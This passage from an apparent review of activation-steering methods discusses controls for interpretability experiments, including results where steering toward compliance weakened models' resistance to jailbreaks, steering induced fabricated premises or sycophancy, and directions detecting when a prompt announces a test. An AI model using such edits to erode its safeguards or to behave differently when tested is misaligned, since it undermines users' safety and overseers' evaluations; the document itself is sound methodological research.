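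Averaging activations also assumes that the differences it removes can be ignored. Wurgaft and colleagues first averaged over all questions with the same answer, which gave one loop for the days of the week. When they grouped the questions by how many days Llama-3.1-70B had to add, they found a stack of loops, with less certain answers for larger numbers. Steering around a single loop ignores this second dimension.

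Learning the shape from data removes some of these choices and adds others. Oozeer and colleagues don't need to specify an order, but they choose the list of words whose probabilities count. Luo and colleagues need neither an order nor a word list, but they choose the training text, so "natural" means typical of that text. Wurgaft and colleagues think that fitting manifolds to natural activations could help rule out the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match untrained networks to an algorithm. It would rule out many of them, provided that the researcher doesn't choose the manifold to suit the algorithm.

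### Naturalness against isolation

Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and on ordinary inputs both are 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. A researcher wants to know which entry the model uses. An edit that stays within the natural range has to change both, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Changing only a gives (−1, 1), which no ordinary input produces. The table shows how each edit changes the output of four possible models.

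| Output | Natural edit, to (−1, −1) | Isolating edit, to (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | −2 |
| b | −2 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | −2 | −1 |
| b − 2 × ReLU(b − a − 1) | −2 | −2 |

The natural edit gives the same result for all four models, as would any other natural edit, because the models agree whenever a = b. It shows that the output depends on the concept, but not which entry the output uses. The isolating edit separates the first three models. The fourth uses only b on ordinary inputs, but its hidden unit turns on when b exceeds a by more than 1, so the isolating edit makes it look exactly like the first.

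No constraint on the edit removes this conflict, though a smaller edit can help. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1) lowers the first model's output by 0.1 and leaves the fourth model's unchanged, because the fourth model's hidden unit stays off unless a is negative. This works because the first model's output responds smoothly to a. If that output depended only on the sign of a, the small edit would not change it.

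The conflict is milder when two features often, but not always, occur together. If favourable reviews are usually long, a researcher can collect short favourable ones and compare activations that differ in only one respect. Wurgaft and colleagues studied an ideal case, a task in which words stood for positions on a five-by-five grid and the model learned the layout from a long random walk. Every combination of row and column occurred, so they could steer along one coordinate with little effect on the other while staying on the fitted surface.

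For some pairs of features, ordinary text offers no such examples. For instance, no grammatical English sentence shows what the model does when its representations of the subject's number and the verb's number disagree. An ungrammatical prompt might, but then the input is abnormal instead of the activation.

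## Controls that separate a concept's effect from a disturbance

In most steering studies, researchers compare the edit with a control instead of trying to keep the edit natural. The control is a second experiment that disturbs the model in a similar way but leaves out the concept. If it changes the output just as much, the concept isn't needed to explain the effect. How much a control proves depends on what it shares with the edit. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, shares only that length with the steering vector.

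### Random directions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked whether language models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning (the chain of thought). They gave five models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The models reasoned step by step, then chose (A) or (B), with "yes" randomly assigned to one of the letters. At the last token before the reasoning, the researchers computed the difference between a model's mean activation on questions it went on to answer "yes" and its mean activation on those it answered "no".

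As a probe, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. The models also seldom needed the reasoning they wrote. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

They then took questions the model had first answered correctly and steered it along this direction towards the opposite answer at every token it generated. As a control, they drew a new random direction for each question, perpendicular to the probe's direction and of the same length. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random ones for every model and task. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because random directions affected them less.

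The random flip rate generally levelled off near 50%. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that has lost the ability to reason will guess, and guessing between two answers flips half of them. A flip rate well above 50% therefore needs another explanation. It could come from a bias towards "yes" or "no" that is unrelated to the question, but this control can't show how common such biases are. If half the random directions pushed the model firmly towards "yes" and the other half towards "no", the first half would flip every "no" and the second half would flip none, so the average would still be 50%. Testing each random direction on the whole set of questions, and reporting the spread as well as the average, would reveal these biases.

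The doses were also large, ranging from 2 to 20 times the natural mean difference between "yes" and "no" questions at the site where the researchers measured it. The control used 50 questions per condition, including some that the model had answered wrongly. Wrong answers are probably less settled and easier to flip, so this mismatch is more likely to have hidden part of the probe's advantage than to have created it.

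Cox and colleagues argue that steering doesn't cause a general loss of reasoning, because steered models can invent false premises that support their new answers. One model, for example, justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But in a random sample of 200 flipped answers, drawn to check their automated judge, the judge had classed 108 as having a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and only 47 as having a false premise and a conclusion that did. So more than half of the sample looked like the incoherent reasoning that a general disturbance would produce. Judging answers flipped by random directions in the same way would show whether coherent fabrication is specific to the probe's direction.

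The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe had an AUROC above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering along it flipped hardly any more answers than steering along random directions.

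### Why random directions are easy to beat

A random direction almost always misses the few directions to which the output is sensitive. If g is the gradient of some logit difference, a small push of length 1 changes that difference by at most ‖g‖. In d dimensions, a random push of the same length typically changes it by about

‖g‖/√d.

For an activation with 3,584 entries, √d is about 60, so a typical random push has about a sixtieth of the largest possible effect. A push at 85° to the gradient, which is nearly perpendicular, has about five times the effect of a typical random one. A push along a probe can therefore easily have more effect than a random push if the probe picks up any variation that later layers respond to, whatever that variation represents.

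In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this difference while steering four models on multiple-choice questions. They used gradients to find a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, to which the choice between answer letters was most sensitive. They then made random directions from randomly weighted combinations of natural activations, and compared pushes inside this subspace with pushes outside it. The pushes inside shifted the answer probabilities by 0.0907 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.0017 for the pushes outside. The shift was 53 times larger inside the subspace, although those pushes were less than half as long.

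A random direction inside the sensitive subspace is a much stricter control. The part of the steering vector in this subspace disturbed the answers about as much overall (0.1029) as the random directions did, but it moved them consistently towards the letter that had stood for the target answer. It widened that letter's lead over the other by 0.207 in probability, against 0.009 for the random directions, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the effect.

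The number of random directions also limits how significant the result can be. If the steering vector were no different from K random ones, it would still beat them all with probability 1/(K + 1). Beating ten is therefore significant only at about the 9% level, and reaching 5% requires beating 19. In this experiment the gap was so large that more random directions would probably not have changed the conclusion.

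### Reassigning the answer letters

A steering vector that outperforms every random direction may still represent something other than the intended concept. Gao and colleagues used NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompt assigned A to taboo, B to normal and C to expected. They computed the difference in mean activations between pairs of labels at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through each model, and steered with 0.8 times that difference. This is close to the natural difference between labels, so any problem would not come from steering too strongly.

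In this prompt, C stands for "expected", so a push towards the concept looks the same as a push towards the letter. To separate them, the researchers kept the vector and the questions the same but changed what the letters stood for. If A now means "expected", a vector for the concept should push the model towards A, while a vector for the letter should still push it towards C.

The table shows the average effect across three steering directions (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). Each number is the change in the target answer's log-probability minus the change for the answer the model was steered away from, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

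| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect measured by the original letters | Effect measured by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering multiplied the odds of the target answer over the other answer by about 100. A researcher who tested only this prompt would have reported excellent control over the model's moral judgements. But after every reassignment of the letters, the effect of steering depended more on the old letters than on the meaning of the answers.

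The vectors probably carry some information about meaning as well as letters. Suppose steering only raised the target's old letter and lowered the other old letter by the same amount. The effect measured by meaning would then average zero in the last three rows, where two labels swap places, and minus half the letter effect in the two rows where all three labels move. All five measured values are at least slightly higher than this.

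The options always appeared in the same order, so the vector might have favoured a row of the list. The researchers therefore also varied the order and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In every model, the effect followed the identifier's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row. The effect was much weaker with the new identifiers, falling in Gemma from 3.36 with A, B, C to 0.28 with X, Y, Z. Qwen was an exception in this larger experiment, because there the effect followed meaning more than identifiers.

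The part of the steering vector in the letter-sensitive subspace had only 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of its effect on the letters. Removing that part did not uncover a strong effect on meaning. Building the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any answer options, removed 98% of the letter effect, but the effect on meaning was small too.

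Results on two other datasets were mixed. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, steering followed letters in three of the four models and meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, steering followed meaning on average after every reassignment, but the researchers steered at earlier layers in three of the four models. Meaning also had a slight advantage at half depth on NormBank, so the difference may come from the layer rather than the dataset.

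Researchers can reduce this confound when they build the vector. Gao and colleagues averaged six mean differences, one for each assignment of letters, so that preferences for particular letters tended to cancel. The new vector followed meaning more than identifiers in every model but Mistral. Averaging reduced the vector's effect with the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 and raised its effect on answers spelled out as words from 2.85 to 3.91. Cox and colleagues avoided the confound by assigning "yes" to A or B at random.

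Multiple-choice answers can also mislead about what a model will write. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for refusal in two Llama-2 models. The vectors pushed the models strongly towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, even when the option letters were swapped, but did not detectably increase refusals in free text. Vectors for sycophancy did not increase sycophantic choices but made written answers more sycophantic, by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The doses differed between the two formats, so the effect sizes aren't comparable, but the formats lead to conflicting conclusions about whether each set of vectors works.

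### The same kind of edit at another position

If an edit works only by making an activation unusual, we might expect a similar edit at a neighbouring token to work too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested this on Gemma 3 27B. The model saw a trivia question with its own earlier answer and rated its confidence in that answer on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers intervened at the line break right after the answer and, for comparison, at the next token.

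The steering vectors were built from the 25 questions with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence according to the vector's sign, but steering at the next token had no effect. Both edits moved the activations about equally far, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the difference.

A patching experiment gave the same result. The researchers replaced the answer's word vectors with averages so that the model could no longer judge the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the effect, while restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%. Linear probes could read the model's confidence at both positions, so the next token is another case where information is decodable but has no detectable effect.

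However, the rest of the model may read more from one position than the other. If later tokens attend little to the next token, no edit there will matter, meaningful or not, while even a meaningless disturbance at the line break might change the output.

To test for this, the researchers kept editing at the line break but swapped in activations from other questions. In a high-confidence question, they replaced the activation with one from either another high-confidence question or a low-confidence question. Both swaps replace the same amount of the original, so they should cause similar disturbance. Only the low-confidence activation systematically lowered the stated confidence, and putting a high-confidence activation into a low-confidence question raised it. The researchers also matched the questions and answers for length. This is much better evidence than the comparison between positions,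 because the site and the kind of edit stay the same. It still doesn't show that the relevant content is confidence itself, since high- and low-confidence questions may also differ in difficulty or in how familiar their subjects are.

### Testing what should stay the same

The controls so far test whether something else could have produced the intended change. Researchers can also test whether the edit caused unintended changes. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such changes specificity and distinguish three levels. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour, and robust specificity if it also preserves that related behaviour on unusual or adversarial inputs.

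They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models were still supposed to refuse harmful requests, including ones with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. They tried five steering methods. The table gives the results before and after steering along a linear probe.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
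|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.48 |

Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so the steering did not simply damage the models. Safety fell by at most 0.10 on ordinary harmful requests, but every model became less safe against jailbreaks, and Llama 8B lost more than half of its resistance to them.

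The good result on ordinary harmful requests comes partly from how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. For overrefusal, they picked the strength that gave the largest gap between the rates of answering harmless and harmful requests on a validation set, which favours settings that preserve refusals of harmful requests. They did not use jailbreaks in this selection, so the jailbreak test is more independent.

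One hypothesis is that jailbreaks make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless ones, so steering towards compliance would affect both. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show whether steering in any direction weakens resistance to jailbreaks.

An edit can fail a specificity test and still act on a mechanism the model normally uses. For example, a model might refuse both harmful requests and, by mistake, some harmless ones because of a single estimate of how dangerous they are. An edit that lowered this estimate would also make the model answer harmful requests. The failure would show that the direction represents something broader than mistaken refusal.

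A useful test of a vector meant to repair a reasoning fault is whether it leaves correct reasoning intact. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests vectors on logical rules that the model already handles. Llama's vector was meant to help it recognise contradictions, but no strength restored this ability without destroying the model's competence on the other rules. The vector mostly pushed the model towards the label "contradiction", so it would have looked like a repair if tested only on contradictions the model had missed. On a set of MNLI examples where the model had been at least 95% accurate, vectors applied in late layers reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

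### Different wordings and shuffled labels

Researchers usually build a direction from one set of prompts, and the direction can depend heavily on their wording. To see how much this affects conclusions about the concept "this prompt announces a test", Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, test detection tended to improve with model size for 21 pairs of wordings and worsen for 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to 0.94.

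Noël did not steer, but the same control would work for steering. A researcher could build a direction from each of several wordings and steer with each one separately. If only one works, the effect probably depends on something particular to that wording. If they all work, the cause is probably something the wordings share, though this could still be an unintended feature such as the format of the question.

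Noël also ran a control with shuffled labels, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. An earlier study had built its direction from 204 pairs of prompts by averaging the differences aᵢ − bᵢ between their activations. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

This control uses the same activations but discards which prompt in each pair was which. The resulting directions still reached, on average, between 70% and 116% of the published detection scores, depending on the model and the prompt format. One reason is that the two classes of test prompt looked so different that a classifier that only counted words could separate them almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993). The scoring also took the best layer and ignored the direction's sign, which gives a meaningless direction many chances to score well.

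Shuffled labels would also make a better steering control than random directions. The shuffled direction is a mixture of differences between real prompts, so it lies where activations naturally vary. It will usually be shorter than the true mean difference because the reversed terms partly cancel, so the researcher has to rescale it before comparing effects. This control can't detect a confound that accompanies the true labels. In NormBank, shuffling would break the labels' link with both the letters and the meaning, so a vector that followed only the letters would still have a larger effect than the shuffled direction.

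### Randomised networks

Researchers can also test a method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using randomised networks as well as statistical controls. If the method still appears to find a mechanism, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of one. DAS found a working direction even in the GPT-2 small layer that Makelov and colleagues randomised, and the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues also worked on untrained models.

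Testing a method on a network with random weights is most useful when the method uses the output to choose the edit. HDMI, for example, would raise the score of "are" relative to "is" at the last layer even in such a network, so the test would show that this effect does not depend on what the model learned.

Ordinary probes are different, because researchers fit them to labels without using the output. A probe may be accurate on an untrained network, since random layers can preserve much information about the input. But there is no particular reason to expect steering along it to favour words that express the concept, because the network has never learned what those words mean. Most probes would therefore pass this control easily, including many whose effects in the trained model come from an unusual route. Randomising only the layer that the researcher edits, as Makelov and colleagues did,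 is a more demanding control because the rest of the model can still turn a suitable edit into sensible words.

A hidden pathway in the trained model could pass every control in the table below if it responded more to the probe's direction than to the alternatives. These controls therefore need to be used together with the comparison to whole-state patching and a natural change of input.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What remains possible |
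|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect | The direction is merely one to which the output is sensitive |
| Random direction in the sensitive subspace | Any push to which the output is sensitive has the effect | The direction represents a letter or another correlated feature |
| Neighbouring position | A similar disturbance works at any token | The rest of the model reads little from the other token |
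| Swap between inputs with the same value of the concept | Replacing the activation is enough | Another feature varies with the concept |
| Reassigned answer letters | The edit favours particular letters | The edit does not affect free text |
| Related tasks and adversarial inputs | The edit causes broad damage or a label bias | Side effects appear on inputs nobody tested |
| Several prompt wordings | The effect depends on one wording | All the wordings share a confound |
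| Shuffled labels | Any direction built from these texts works | A confound accompanies the true labels |
| Randomised network | The method guarantees the effect | The trained model never uses the pathway on ordinary inputs |
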